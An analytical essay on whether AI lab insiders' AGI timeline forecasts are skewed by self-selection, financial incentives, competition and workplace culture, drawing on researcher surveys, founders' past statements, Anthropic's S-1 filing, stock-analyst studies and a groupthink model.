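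AI Impacts, which studies AI forecasts, argues that selection probably explains part of this pattern. Optimists are more likely to enter AI, and people who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to enter AGI research. The group says the resulting bias is probably no larger than the two-decade gap, because other things, such as wishful thinking, could also have contributed to the gap. It also places most of the bias in the AGI group, because when a few optimists leave a large profession to form a small subfield, the subfield's average changes much more than the profession's.

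AI Impacts' main caveat is that expertise could produce the same gap, since people who work on AGI may know more about it than people who work on, say, image compression. The gap may also not be a reliable upper limit on selection bias. If expertise makes people more aware of the obstacles, it would push their dates later and hide some of the bias, which could then be larger than the gap. AI Impacts acknowledges that expertise could push dates in either direction.

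Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), found a smaller difference. In 2012 and 2013, they asked four groups when there would be a 50% chance that a machine could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

| Group | People who answered | Median date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Participants at AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
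| Participants at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |

The AGI group expected AGI 8 to 10 years earlier than the others did. Counting from the survey, the group expected to wait about 27 years and the others 35 to 37, roughly 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. Four of the weakest filters in the earlier table would be enough to produce that difference.

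Even this gap may depend on who was surveyed. AI Impacts (2018) describes a survey of 60 participants at the 2011 AGI conference, in which nearly half believed that AGI would appear before 2030. Müller and Bostrom's AGI group, most of whom answered at the next conference in the same series, gave a median about ten years later. If a change of audience and wording can move the result by a decade, a ten-year gap between two groups is not strong evidence that their expectations differ. Still, in both comparisons, people who chose to work on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did, well before the work was lucrative.

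### What Legg and Amodei said beforehand

In an unusually precise 2009 post, Legg wrote that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he worked out his probabilities more carefully, 2025 was still the most likely year, but the average was 2028, and he was 90% sure AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

He also gave reasons that readers could check. Supercomputers had kept getting exponentially faster, so he thought computing power was unlikely to remain an obstacle and the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He found neuroscience encouraging because the brain seemed to use a form of reinforcement learning (learning from reward) similar to one computer scientists already knew. Legg saw the cortex as the hard part, but guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce something powerful enough to play its role.

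Shulman challenged the 90% figure, arguing that if equally clever and well-informed people gave very different dates, Legg needed to explain why they were wrong. Legg answered that very few people followed all three of neuroscience, AGI design and the growth of computing power, and that the handful he had asked gave similar estimates. He admitted that there was "quite likely a selection bias" both in whom he asked and in who bothered to study all those subjects. Anyone who relies on a lab's internal consensus today faces the same problem of selection bias.

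The forecast then barely moved. Legg told TIME in 2023 that he hadn't changed his mind about 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports a more recent interview in which he kept the date but applied it to minimal AGI. He expected full AGI, which could do things like develop new scientific theories, three to six years later. It's unclear which of the two he meant in 2009 when he wrote of "roughly human level" AGI. If he meant something closer to full AGI, his date has slipped by several years.

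On either reading, more than a decade near the top of a leading lab did not make his date earlier. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that he got his short timeline from money, colleagues or secret results, though these may have given him reasons to keep it.

On 27 October 2013, Amodei discussed MIRI's strategy with two of its staff, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, as well as Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, according to MIRI (2014). The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), is edited and partly paraphrased, so its exact wording isn't very reliable.

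Amodei took the danger seriously but often disagreed with Yudkowsky about it. He suggested that many of the AI systems that might threaten the world would first fail because they misunderstood it. He gave no date for AGI. He came closest in a hypothetical where someone, probably Google, "maybe within 10 or 20 years", built a system that could see about as well as the human visual cortex. Vision is a small part of what AGI requires, and he used the hypothetical to set up a question about safety.

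When Wiblin interviewed him in July 2017, Amodei had worked at OpenAI for about a year. He was sure that AGI would happen eventually, and planned to stay in research until it did, "whenever that is". He called the field "relatively early in the game" and described AGI policy as dealing with "distant problems". He does not sound as if he confidently expected AGI within a few years, though he may have had an estimate that he kept private. He made his Davos prediction of 2026 or 2027 seven and a half years later. If he came to expect AGI sooner during that time, he did so while working in the industry, where evidence, colleagues and incentives could all have influenced him.

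Early concern about AI is different from an early AGI forecast, though accounts of the labs' history often treat them as the same. Alexander uses the 2013 discussion to show that Amodei was warning about AI long before he had a company to promote. It is good evidence of that, but it can't show that he expected AGI soon. A person can think AGI is 50 years away and still want to start work on safety now. Amodei's own approach to safety didn't depend on AGI arriving soon either. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's summary of a talk with him that July, he argued that the most valuable safety research would also help with the problems of existing systems.

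Surveys also suggest that many researchers worry about a technology they don't expect for decades. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues in which more than half of 1,580 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. In the 2023 round, the median forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047.

Two founders are a very small and non-random sample. Legg's old blog post is famous because he went on to co-found DeepMind, while few people look up the forecasts of those who expected AGI in 2025 but went into other fields. Testing for selection among ordinary staff would require AGI dates that several hundred applicants, including rejected ones, wrote down before their interviews. No lab appears to have published such data.

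### Were early believers selected for being right?

Defenders of the labs can accept all of this and still argue that selection is no reason to discount insiders' dates. The founders and early staff committed to scaling, the idea that AI improves reliably with more computing power and data. Most researchers doubted it at the time, but it turned out to be right. On this view, the labs brought together the people who understood the technology best, and that understanding also led them to expect AGI early.

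Other researchers' forecasts lend this some support. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that in 2022, surveyed AI researchers thought AI would not be able to write simple Python code until about 2027. It could by 2024 at the latest, and arguably in 2023. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the researchers' median date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier. TIME reported that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most honoured researchers, had once thought Legg's forecast crazy. In 2023 both came to expect human-level AI within 5 to 20 years.

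This affects the regression example, which pulled the recruits' 5.4 years back towards the profession's 20. If the profession's figure is twice as long as it should be, the calculation should start from 10 years instead, which gives about 5.2. The recruits' date would then be almost exactly right, even though half of what set them apart was temperament. A group selected for optimism isn't necessarily too optimistic, because everyone else may be too pessimistic.

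But a successful bet is weaker evidence of insight than it seems. Suppose 100 people made bold bets on AI, 10 with real insight and 90 guessing. If those with insight had a 90% chance of being right and the guessers 20%, 9 insightful people and 18 lucky ones would be right. The share with insight would rise from 10% among everyone who bet to a third among the winners, but most of the winners would still have been guessing. If all 27 then made a second, unrelated bet with the same odds, about 70% of those who won again would have real insight. A run of separate successes is therefore much stronger evidence than one famous success, and the early believers' forecasting record would show how long a run they have had.

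Someone could also correctly predict that larger models would keep improving but misjudge how much improvement AGI needs, and so be wrong by 15 years about when it will arrive. Amodei, for example, formed or at least recorded his belief in scaling at about the time that he was calling AGI's policy problems distant. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he wrote down his "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", an early statement of the case for scaling, in 2017, but he also recalled that GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model, had just come out, which would make it 2018. He was already at OpenAI by then, so his belief in scaling came before Anthropic but not before his first job at a frontier lab.

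The defence also applies to fewer people each year. An engineer who joined OpenAI in 2017, when it had about 55 staff, was taking a risk on an unpopular idea, but by 2025 OpenAI was one of the most famous companies in the world and scaling had become the standard view. Most of the thousands of people who now work at frontier labs joined so late that their choice of employer isn't evidence of foresight.

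## Do money and competition push insiders towards early dates?

Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The shares closed their first day higher, at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), but another report valued the company at $1.3 trillion at that close (Bhuiyan, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, 2026). The two valuations imply about 18 billion and 13 billion shares, so the larger count probably includes shares that staff and investors have a right to but don't yet own.

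Existing sales explain only part of this price. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports third-quarter 2026 revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. The $1.3 trillion price is about 19 times that annual figure. The rest of the price reflects the growth investors expect, which depends on what they think AI will be able to do and when.

Money and competition probably affect how lab leaders talk about AGI. But the fact that insiders stand to gain from early dates doesn't prove that any of them has changed a forecast for that reason, and they also have reasons to predict late dates or give none.

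### What an early date can buy

An early date can help a lab raise money because investors pay more for profits that come sooner. Suppose AGI would earn a lab the same profits whenever it arrived, and investors discount future money by 10% a year. Those profits would be worth about 1.9 times as much today (1.1⁷) if AGI arrived in 2029 rather than 2036.

Labs also need far more money than they used to. In February 2016, Altman asked Elon Musk for $20 million a year for three years, according to an email in the Tech Emails archive. Anthropic has now committed $750 billion to computing, as Mills reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026). Investors who expect rapid growth are easily disappointed. Anthropic's revenue rose by 45% in one quarter, and Mowshowitz notes that the company's valuation on prediction markets fell by about 4% on the news.

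Shares give staff a personal stake. Brockman testified in May 2026 that his holding in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Ordinary employees own far less, though one researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 had about $2 million at risk. A hypothetical employee with 10,000 Anthropic shares would have gained about $140,000 on the first day of trading.

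Brockman can affect what investors believe, but an engineer's opinion doesn't move the share price, so an engineer who tells a friend that AGI will arrive in 2028 gains nothing by exaggerating. Owning shares is therefore more likely to bias what ordinary staff believe than to make them exaggerate deliberately, since it is pleasant to think your shares will be worth ten times as much in three years. If this effect were strong, though, lab staff should expect AGI much earlier than similar people elsewhere, and the LEAP survey found no clear sign of that among its respondents.

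Recruiting gives labs another reason to name early dates. OpenAI's old pitch, "just come build AGI", works better if recruits expect AGI to be built while they still work there. An early date also makes an offer of shares look more generous. Labs would find it hard to persuade existing staff in the same way, because staff can compare the pitch with what they see at work.

Competition between labs also makes early dates useful. On 25 May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. The email opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' correspondence. This argument for moving fast is much more persuasive if AGI is near, because if Google needed until 2070, there would be plenty of time to try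 something else.

Two years later, Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested that a coalition of labs might prevent an arms race. He recalled, in a *New Yorker* article quoted by Alexander, that Brockman kept returning to "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" This is one person's memory of a dispute, but it suggests that OpenAI's leaders were thinking about money and rivalry well before ChatGPT.

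Finally, early dates can bring influence over policy. A minister who expects AGI in 2028 has more reason to take a call from Altman than one who expects it in 2060. How the labs would use this influence is less clear. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026, while preparing its share offering, Anthropic urged the whole industry to pause AI development. A pause that bound everyone would stop rivals from overtaking Anthropic, but it would also prevent Anthropic from building the models its new shareholders would be funding.

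### Taylor's charge of a "scam"

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who had worked at MIRI, argued in *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019) that pressures like these were systematically distorting what people said about AGI. The essay begins with an AI organisation that said AGI would probably arrive within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, saying that publishing them would help others build AGI sooner. A colleague of Taylor's called this a really good lie because nobody could disprove it.

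Taylor thought the colleague was probably right. Leaders of AI projects have to justify the money they ask for, and their projects look more valuable if success is close. One of Taylor's examples was the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who said in 2009 that a simulation of the human brain was possible within ten years. Markram later led the Human Brain Project, which the European Union funded years before the ten years were up, with a planned budget of about €1 billion.

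The essay's strongest point is about secrecy. An organisation can say that it has secret reasons whether or not it has any evidence, so the claim should change a listener's mind very little. The organisation may still be telling the truth, and Taylor's critics pointed out that some technical secrets are worth keeping. A physicist who had worked out how to build an atomic bomb in 1940 would have had good reason not to publish the details just to prove that one was possible.

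Readers of the essay suggested two partial solutions. The organisation could publish its probabilities for different dates and say roughly how much they depended on secret technical ideas rather than public evidence. Someone both sides trusted could also look at the secrets and report back. Both methods make bluffing riskier than it is when the organisation only says "we have our reasons", though neither lets an outsider check the reasoning.

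Scott Alexander, one of the critics, agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic about AGI, but said most people he knew who expected it early worked for non-profits. He also argued that someone could write an equally convincing essay about biases towards late dates. For instance, researchers who remembered earlier collapses in AI funding had reason to sound cautious, because they might lose their grants after another round of broken promises. We can conclude little from a list of biases in one direction unless we know how strong the opposite biases are.

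Taylor replied that she could not have written an equally convincing essay about the opposite bias without lying. She thought it was reasonable to present one side of a case, as lawyers do in court. Another commenter added that non-profits and universities have incentives too, because a new technology with great risks makes their advice more valuable.

They also disagreed about the word "scam". Alexander objected to calling people liars if they honestly reported unconsciously biased reasoning. Taylor thought the social process was much the same whether or not the people in it knew what they were doing. Taylor has a point if you only want to know how far to trust a date, since a sincere ten-year error is as large as a dishonest one. But the difference matters when looking for evidence, because a private diary might expose a lie but not a motivated belief.

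Six years later, a participant who had shared Taylor's scepticism about the hype wrote that AI's boosters had been right about the direction in 2019, "whatever their incentives", and that most people had underrated AI. That doesn't settle the argument about AGI, because the secretive organisation's 20-year forecast runs until 2039, but it is a reason not to treat a claim as refuted just because the people making it have a motive.

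### Warnings about danger are not forecasts

In October 2026, Alexander addressed a related accusation, that AI companies warn about the dangers of AI in order to help their businesses. In the three versions he describes, the companies want to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from harms such as plagiarism, or to persuade governments that only a few large firms can be trusted with AI. He considers all three "clearly false" because independent experts are just as worried, the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and the alleged plots would be very stupid.

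His evidence from independent experts is good. Many of the academic researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed see a serious risk of extinction, and 72% of respondents in the 2024 round wanted safety research to get more priority. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger, and Yoshua Bengio began campaigning the same year. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried, which is evidence against the idea that owning an AI company makes people predict doom.

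The same argument doesn't work for dates. Academics may be as worried as lab leaders, but they expect AGI later. Their median date in the 2023 survey, 2047, was about 20 years after Amodei's. Hinton and Bengio are better evidence, because their estimates of 5 to 20 years were much closer to the labs' estimates, but they are only two people.

Alexander's evidence about the past has a similar limit, since Amodei's early warnings came without an AGI date. The claim that a plot would be stupid is also much weaker for dates, because telling customers that your product will soon do most of their work is ordinary advertising, while telling them it might kill them is a strange way to sell it. A company could therefore be sincere about the danger of AI and still be too optimistic about its progress.

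Some warnings do imply something about timing. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10%, according to the news site The State of AI. AI can't do that before it becomes extremely capable, so Hubinger must think there is at least a 10% chance of extremely capable AI within the decade. But someone who thought such AI was as likely as not by 2050 could also give it a 10% chance of arriving within the decade.

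### What an early date can cost

An executive who predicts AGI soon, and warns that it will be dangerous, gives governments a reason to regulate the company. If a model causes serious harm in 2028, a lawyer could cite the prediction in court and ask why the company released the model after its own chief executive had warned of the danger. Such warnings may also make customers hesitate to build their businesses around the company's products.

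Anthropic has described some of these dangers to its investors. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned them that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also described its dispute with the Pentagon, which could damage its reputation and drive customers away. That dispute is weak evidence about whether predicting early dates harms a company. The government penalised Anthropic after it refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and could have done so whatever Amodei had predicted about AGI.

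These drawbacks apply mostly to forecasts that AGI will be both early and dangerous. An executive who wants the benefits of an early date without the regulation can predict AGI in 2028 and talk about curing cancer. The incentives are therefore more likely to produce optimistic early forecasts than frightening ones. Commercial motives explain Amodei's mixture of early dates and warnings less well than they would explain an early date alone.

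A prediction brings investment, recruits and headlines immediately. Missing the date is embarrassing, but only years later, if anyone remembers, and often not for long. The speaker can also say that AGI has arrived under a looser definition, or that only the schedule slipped. A forecast like "most white-collar work by the end of 2027" is riskier to make than "AGI in a few years", so an insider who gives a precise definition and a date deserves some credit for taking that risk.

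Executives can reduce the risk by staying silent, and many do. But we then hear mainly from those who expect to gain more than they lose by giving early dates, so incentives can also distort the public picture in this way, even if every speaker is honest.

### What happened to stock analysts

Stock analysts, whose forecasts are much easier to check than AGI dates, offer the most useful comparison. They predict companies' earnings, and many work for brokerage houses that profit when clients buy shares. In *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), the economists Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik studied roughly 12,000 analysts at about 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. They compared the analysts' forecasts with their later moves to more or less prestigious houses.

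Accurate analysts had better careers, but among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than their peers did better. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, for analysts covering companies whose shares their own employer had helped sell. The same was true during the stock market boom of the late 1990s.

Frontier labs share several of these features. Their executives make forecasts about a product their company sells, during an investment boom, to an audience that includes people who may buy its shares. The study shows that employers can reward optimism even in a profession that is supposed to value accuracy.

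In one respect the problem should be worse for AGI, because accuracy can't do much to restrain optimism if nobody can measure it in time. Analysts make many earnings forecasts and find out within months whether each was right, so a consistently bad forecaster is easy to spot. An AGI date may take ten years to test, and the people involved may then disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

The comparison is also much weaker for lab staff than for executives. Hong and Kubik measured rewards for individual analysts who were paid to make forecasts, whereas lab engineers are paid to make software work. Nobody has shown that labs promote engineers who expect AGI early. To test this, researchers would need the private forecasts and career records of several hundred employees, and would have to compare people who did equally good work.

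We also can't tell from the analysts' careers what they believed, because an analyst who knowingly exaggerated would have earned the same reward as one who was naturally optimistic. Brokerage houses could even have created another selection effect by giving their best jobs to optimists, without causing anyone to change a forecast.

### Private emails and a diary

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders, *Musk v. Altman*, revealed many of the founders' private messages. If the founders had been exaggerating, we might expect them to give later dates to one another than they gave to the public.

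A few messages do contain something like a forecast. On 19 February 2016, Musk emailed three OpenAI colleagues about the chance that DeepMind would create what he called a "deep mind". He thought the chance might not pass 50% in two to three years but would probably pass 10%. OpenAI published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. At the end of 2018, he told Altman that OpenAI had no chance of being relevant and that "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis", meaning Hassabis. Musk seems to have been sincerely worried that a rival would build AGI soon.

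Other messages are less informative about dates. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the founders had reason to believe AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". He was forecasting the hardware cost and gave no date, since "ultimately" could mean 2025 or 2060.

Private emails can be sales pitches too, so they are good evidence of what the writer believes only if the writer wants nothing from the recipient. Six days after Musk's message about DeepMind, Altman asked him for $20 million a year. The founders needed Musk's money, so they had a reason to sound confident when they wrote to him.

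Brockman's diary comes closer to that standard. In 2017 he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", so he was thinking about his own wealth while the founders were deciding how to pay for AGI. Local News Matters' trial coverage describes "intense" discussions that autumn about raising money, including whether to create a for-profit company.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI lawsuits, reported that the judge found Brockman's notes could be read in several ways, one of which would support Musk's claim of fraud. OpenAI published its own account, *The truth Elon left out*, to put the notes in context. The alleged deception was about whether OpenAI would remain a non-profit, and whether Brockman misled Musk about that doesn't settle whether he was honest about AGI.

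Both sides' lawyers also chose their exhibits to win a case about broken promises. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* lists emails, photographs and corporate documents that emerged piece by piece. Nobody appears to have searched the whole record for private AGI dates and compared each with what the same person said publicly at the time. Until someone does, the record offers some evidence that the founders took AGI seriously in private, but almost none about whether their public dates were honest.

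### What Anthropic told investors

Before selling shares in the United States, a company must file a document called an S-1. Officers and directors sign it, and they can be liable if it contains false statements about important facts. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion doesn't become a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. Signers can still be liable if they don't hold the opinion, or if they mislead readers by leaving out facts relevant to it. The law therefore discourages insincere and misleading opinions, but it does little about opinions that people sincerely hold because it suits their interests.

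In its S-1, filed in October 2026, Anthropic told investors that its models were doing a growing share of its coding and research, as Nolan reports. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to "close the loop", so that AI improves itself, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. This supports the view that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say about where the technology is going, since it would be reckless to put the plan in a legal document if they privately thought it was a fantasy.

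The S-1 is less helpful about when this will happen. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Mills's list of the most extreme warnings in the S-1 contains no such date. A company can plan for AI to train its successors without telling investors whether it expects that in 2028 or 2035, and lawyers usually prefer to leave the date out. No one seems to have compared the full S-1 with the dates that Clark and Amodei have given in interviews.

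An S-1 is more useful for checking a company's boasts than its warnings. A company is more likely to be sued over a danger it left out than over one it exaggerated, so it has an incentive to list too many. Anthropic's risk section is 69,800 words long, according to Mills, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic still played down the danger, mentioning the risk of extinction only briefly and trying to sound as much as possible like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic's leaders did adjust their message to their audience, but they made it calmer. That would count against the claim that they talk about extinction to sell shares, because this was the document they used to sell them.

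OpenAI hasn't yet faced this test in public. Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* in late October that OpenAI's share offering was expected next year. Altman said in August that the company might have an AGI-level system by the end of 2026. When OpenAI publishes its own S-1, it will be worth checking whether the filing repeats that claim.

### The AGI clause

For several years, OpenAI had a financial stake in what counted as AGI. Its agreement with Microsoft, its largest investor, gave Microsoft the right to use only the technology that came before AGI. OpenAI said in a description of its corporate structure that its board would decide when AGI had arrived. The board could therefore have denied Microsoft the use of OpenAI's most valuable systems by declaring that they were AGI.

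The clause rewarded OpenAI for declaring that it had reached AGI, rather than for forecasting an early date. Telling the press in 2024 that AGI would arrive in 2027 did not trigger it. Such a forecast might have strengthened OpenAI's position in negotiations by making Microsoft worry about losing access soon, but the clause gave no similar benefit to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, whose leaders also gave early dates.

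OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms of their agreement in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI before then. OpenAI still stood to gain from a declaration, because it would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified it. In September 2026, Brockman said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He also said that the agreement no longer depended on the term "AGI".

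OpenAI never used the clause while it was most valuable, and its president spoke most boldly after the clause had stopped mattering. This counts against the idea that the contract drove OpenAI's claims. It is not conclusive, because declaring AGI in 2024 would probably have led to a fight with Microsoft, whose computers OpenAI needed.

### Do the labs buy computers as if they believed it?

Signing a computing contract is a more expensive way to express a belief than giving an interview. Mills reports that some of Anthropic's agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. Anthropic's customers can cut their spending quickly, so if the company buys too much computing capacity, it will have to pay for machines that nobody uses.

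One objection to Amodei's early dates is that Anthropic could have bought even more computing power. Almost any amount would look cheap if AI will soon be worth trillions of dollars a year. Amodei answered this on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He thought that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" was likely within a few years, but he was much less sure how quickly it would produce revenue, because businesses take time to adopt new technology. He said that if Anthropic bought enough computing power for $1 trillion of revenue in a year and received only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt.

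This is a reasonable answer, and a small example shows why purchases reveal less about beliefs than they seem to. Suppose extra computers cost $100 billion. They will earn $300 billion if AGI arrives by 2028, but only $40 billion if it doesn't. The purchase breaks even when the probability of AGI by 2028 is

(100 − 40) / (300 − 40) ≈ 23%.

A lab should buy the computers whether it thinks the probability is 30% or 95%, so the purchase shows only that its estimate is probably above 23%. A refusal shows even less, because a lab's leaders might sensibly refuse at 60% if losing $60 billion would destroy the company.

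Anthropic's leaders could make its $750 billion of commitments (Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion) without believing that AGI will arrive by 2028. They do have to believe that demand will keep growing fast and that enough revenue will be left over for salaries and other costs. The commitments equal about 11 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Assuming the payments are spread evenly over five years, they come to $150 billion a year, or about 2.2 times current revenue. At 45% growth per quarter, Anthropic's revenue would reach that level in little more than six months.

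Anthropic also told investors that it had underestimated its computing needs in the past. A company might well make that mistake if it were only pretending to expect rapid progress, but also if it believed in rapid progress and feared bankruptcy. The commitments make it hard to argue that Anthropic's leaders privately expect AI to stall. But we can't infer from them whether those leaders expect AGI in 2028 or 2035, or whether a trillion-dollar valuation has made the earlier date easier to believe.

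## Does life inside a lab change what people expect?

Staff at frontier labs regularly talk about AI that could build better AI, and their leaders encourage it, while a university researcher who raises the subject risks looking like a crank. People in both places described this in the 25 interviews that Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) published in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. If such talk changes what people expect, two equally skilled engineers with the same shares and the same evidence could still expect AGI at different dates because of where they work.

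### What researchers said about their workplaces

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers in August and September 2025, and 25 agreed to talk for 40 to 60 minutes. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, and nine were academics, from PhD students to professors. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

Current lab staff mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement. Academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change a whole field, partly because even experts can't tell in advance which ideas will. There were exceptions, including a professor who saw nothing to stop AI from doing a PhD student's work.

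The standard questions didn't ask when AGI would arrive, and someone can see a clear path to it but still expect it to take a long time. The student who doubted AI's creativity also expected it to find much more efficient ways of training models within a year or two. A lab researcher thought AI's contribution to research would grow gradually, with no sudden explosion.

The lab staff gave several reasons for their outlook. One was impressed that leaders themselves raised worries about self-improving AI and urged staff to think about them. Another said that even colleagues who didn't believe in AGI joined these discussions. A former lab researcher put more weight on first-hand experience. He or she said people inside remember what the models could do two and four years earlier, sometimes before the public saw them, and which objections "just turned out to be false".

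Some participants from the labs said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join the labs. More sceptical participants pointed out that labs have more reason than academics to overpromise, because they answer to investors rather than reviewers.

At least one lab researcher relied on public evidence that an academic could have used to make the same calculation. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete about half the time, based on how long they take a human expert. The researcher assumed that this length would keep doubling every four months and guessed that AI was about five doublings from 40-hour tasks. At that rate, AI would reach them in about 20 months, or roughly spring 2027.

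The interviews show how researchers explain their views better than they show how common those views are. Field and colleagues didn't draw a random sample. They found ten of the 25 participants through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations, and most of the rest through papers and workshops on related subjects. One author read the transcripts and identified the themes alone. For the charts that compare groups, the team had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, sort each person's answers into categories.

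The groups are also tiny. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six of the seven lab researchers saw a clear path and four of the nine academics did. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven.

The LEAP survey found little difference between industry and other experts. This may not contradict these interviews, because LEAP asked mostly about measurable events such as driverless taxi rides, and few of its industry members worked at leading labs. A lab engineer could see a clear path to automated AI research and still agree with an academic about driverless taxis. Also, the lab staff who spent an hour discussing intelligence explosions may have been the ones who already took them seriously.

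### How colleagues could change a forecast

Repeated conversation can change someone's mind too slowly for them to notice. Suppose a newcomer who expects to wait 20 years for AGI joins a team that expects to wait 8, and every three months the newcomer's view moves 5% of the remaining distance (on a log scale) towards the team's. After two years the newcomer expects to wait about 14.7 years, and after five years about 11.1. We would expect seeing an unreleased model to change their view more suddenly.

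Deference could speed this up. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising advanced AI, said that more senior employees were generally more worried about the technology, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If the people with the best access and the longest experience are the most worried, a junior employee has a sensible reason to follow them. But the junior employee can't easily tell whether senior colleagues became worried because of something they learned or had always been worried.

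Speaking up also has downsides for doubters, which can hide how much disagreement there is. In a team of 20, for example, 8 people might privately doubt that AGI is close. If the 12 believers always say what they think and the doubters speak up only a quarter of the time, a newcomer to a typical discussion hears 12 believers and 2 doubters. Doubters then seem to make up 14% of the team instead of 40%, and the newcomer may keep quiet too.

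Andrej Karpathy co-founded OpenAI and worked there twice. In March 2026, while he was independent, he said that he felt "more aligned with humanity" outside a frontier lab because of the pressure inside labs over what he could and couldn't say, according to Alberto (2026), in *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*. He also thought that if he stayed outside, his judgement would "inevitably start to drift" away from what was happening at the frontier.

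In OpenAI's early years, much of the field thought that training AI to play games was a route to more general intelligence. Karpathy called this a "misstep" in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He had been suspicious of games, but his own project, an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages, also came far too early, because researchers had not yet built the language models that such agents now run on. People at labs may remember the sceptics' failed objections better than their own failed plans.

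Lab staff still don't all think alike. *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, August 2026) reported that Dario Amodei was worried that new hires didn't share the company's mission. Either Anthropic selects less strictly for believers than it used to, or its culture doesn't convert everyone who arrives.

### Why a group might ignore bad news together

In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou shows how colleagues could reinforce one another's wishful thinking even if nobody cares about fitting in. In his model, people enjoy or dread their future in advance. They can choose how to interpret bad news, or whether to remember it, but ignoring it leads to worse decisions. Each person's income depends partly on what colleagues do.

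Suppose an engineer sees signs that a lab's main approach is failing. If colleagues accept the evidence and change course, the engineer's shares will lose $100,000. If they ignore it and keep spending, the shares will lose $500,000. Suppose also that dreading a loss is half as bad as suffering it. The engineer can avoid the dread by explaining the evidence away, but will then stay too long and miss a better job, losing $200,000.

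| What colleagues do | Cost of dread if the engineer faces the evidence | Cost of ignoring it | Better choice for the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the evidence | $50,000 | $200,000 | Face it |
| Ignore the evidence | $250,000 | $200,000 | Ignore it |

The engineer adopts whichever attitude colleagues hold, realism or denial. Since every colleague faces the same choice, either attitude can sustain itself across the company. Bénabou calls this principle "Mutually Assured Delusion".

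The effect reverses when other people's optimism is useful. If the approach works, but less well than everyone hoped, colleagues who overrate it will work harder and raise the value of the engineer's shares, which makes the bad news less painful and easier to accept. Bénabou describes wishful thinking as contagious when it harms others and self-limiting when it helps them.

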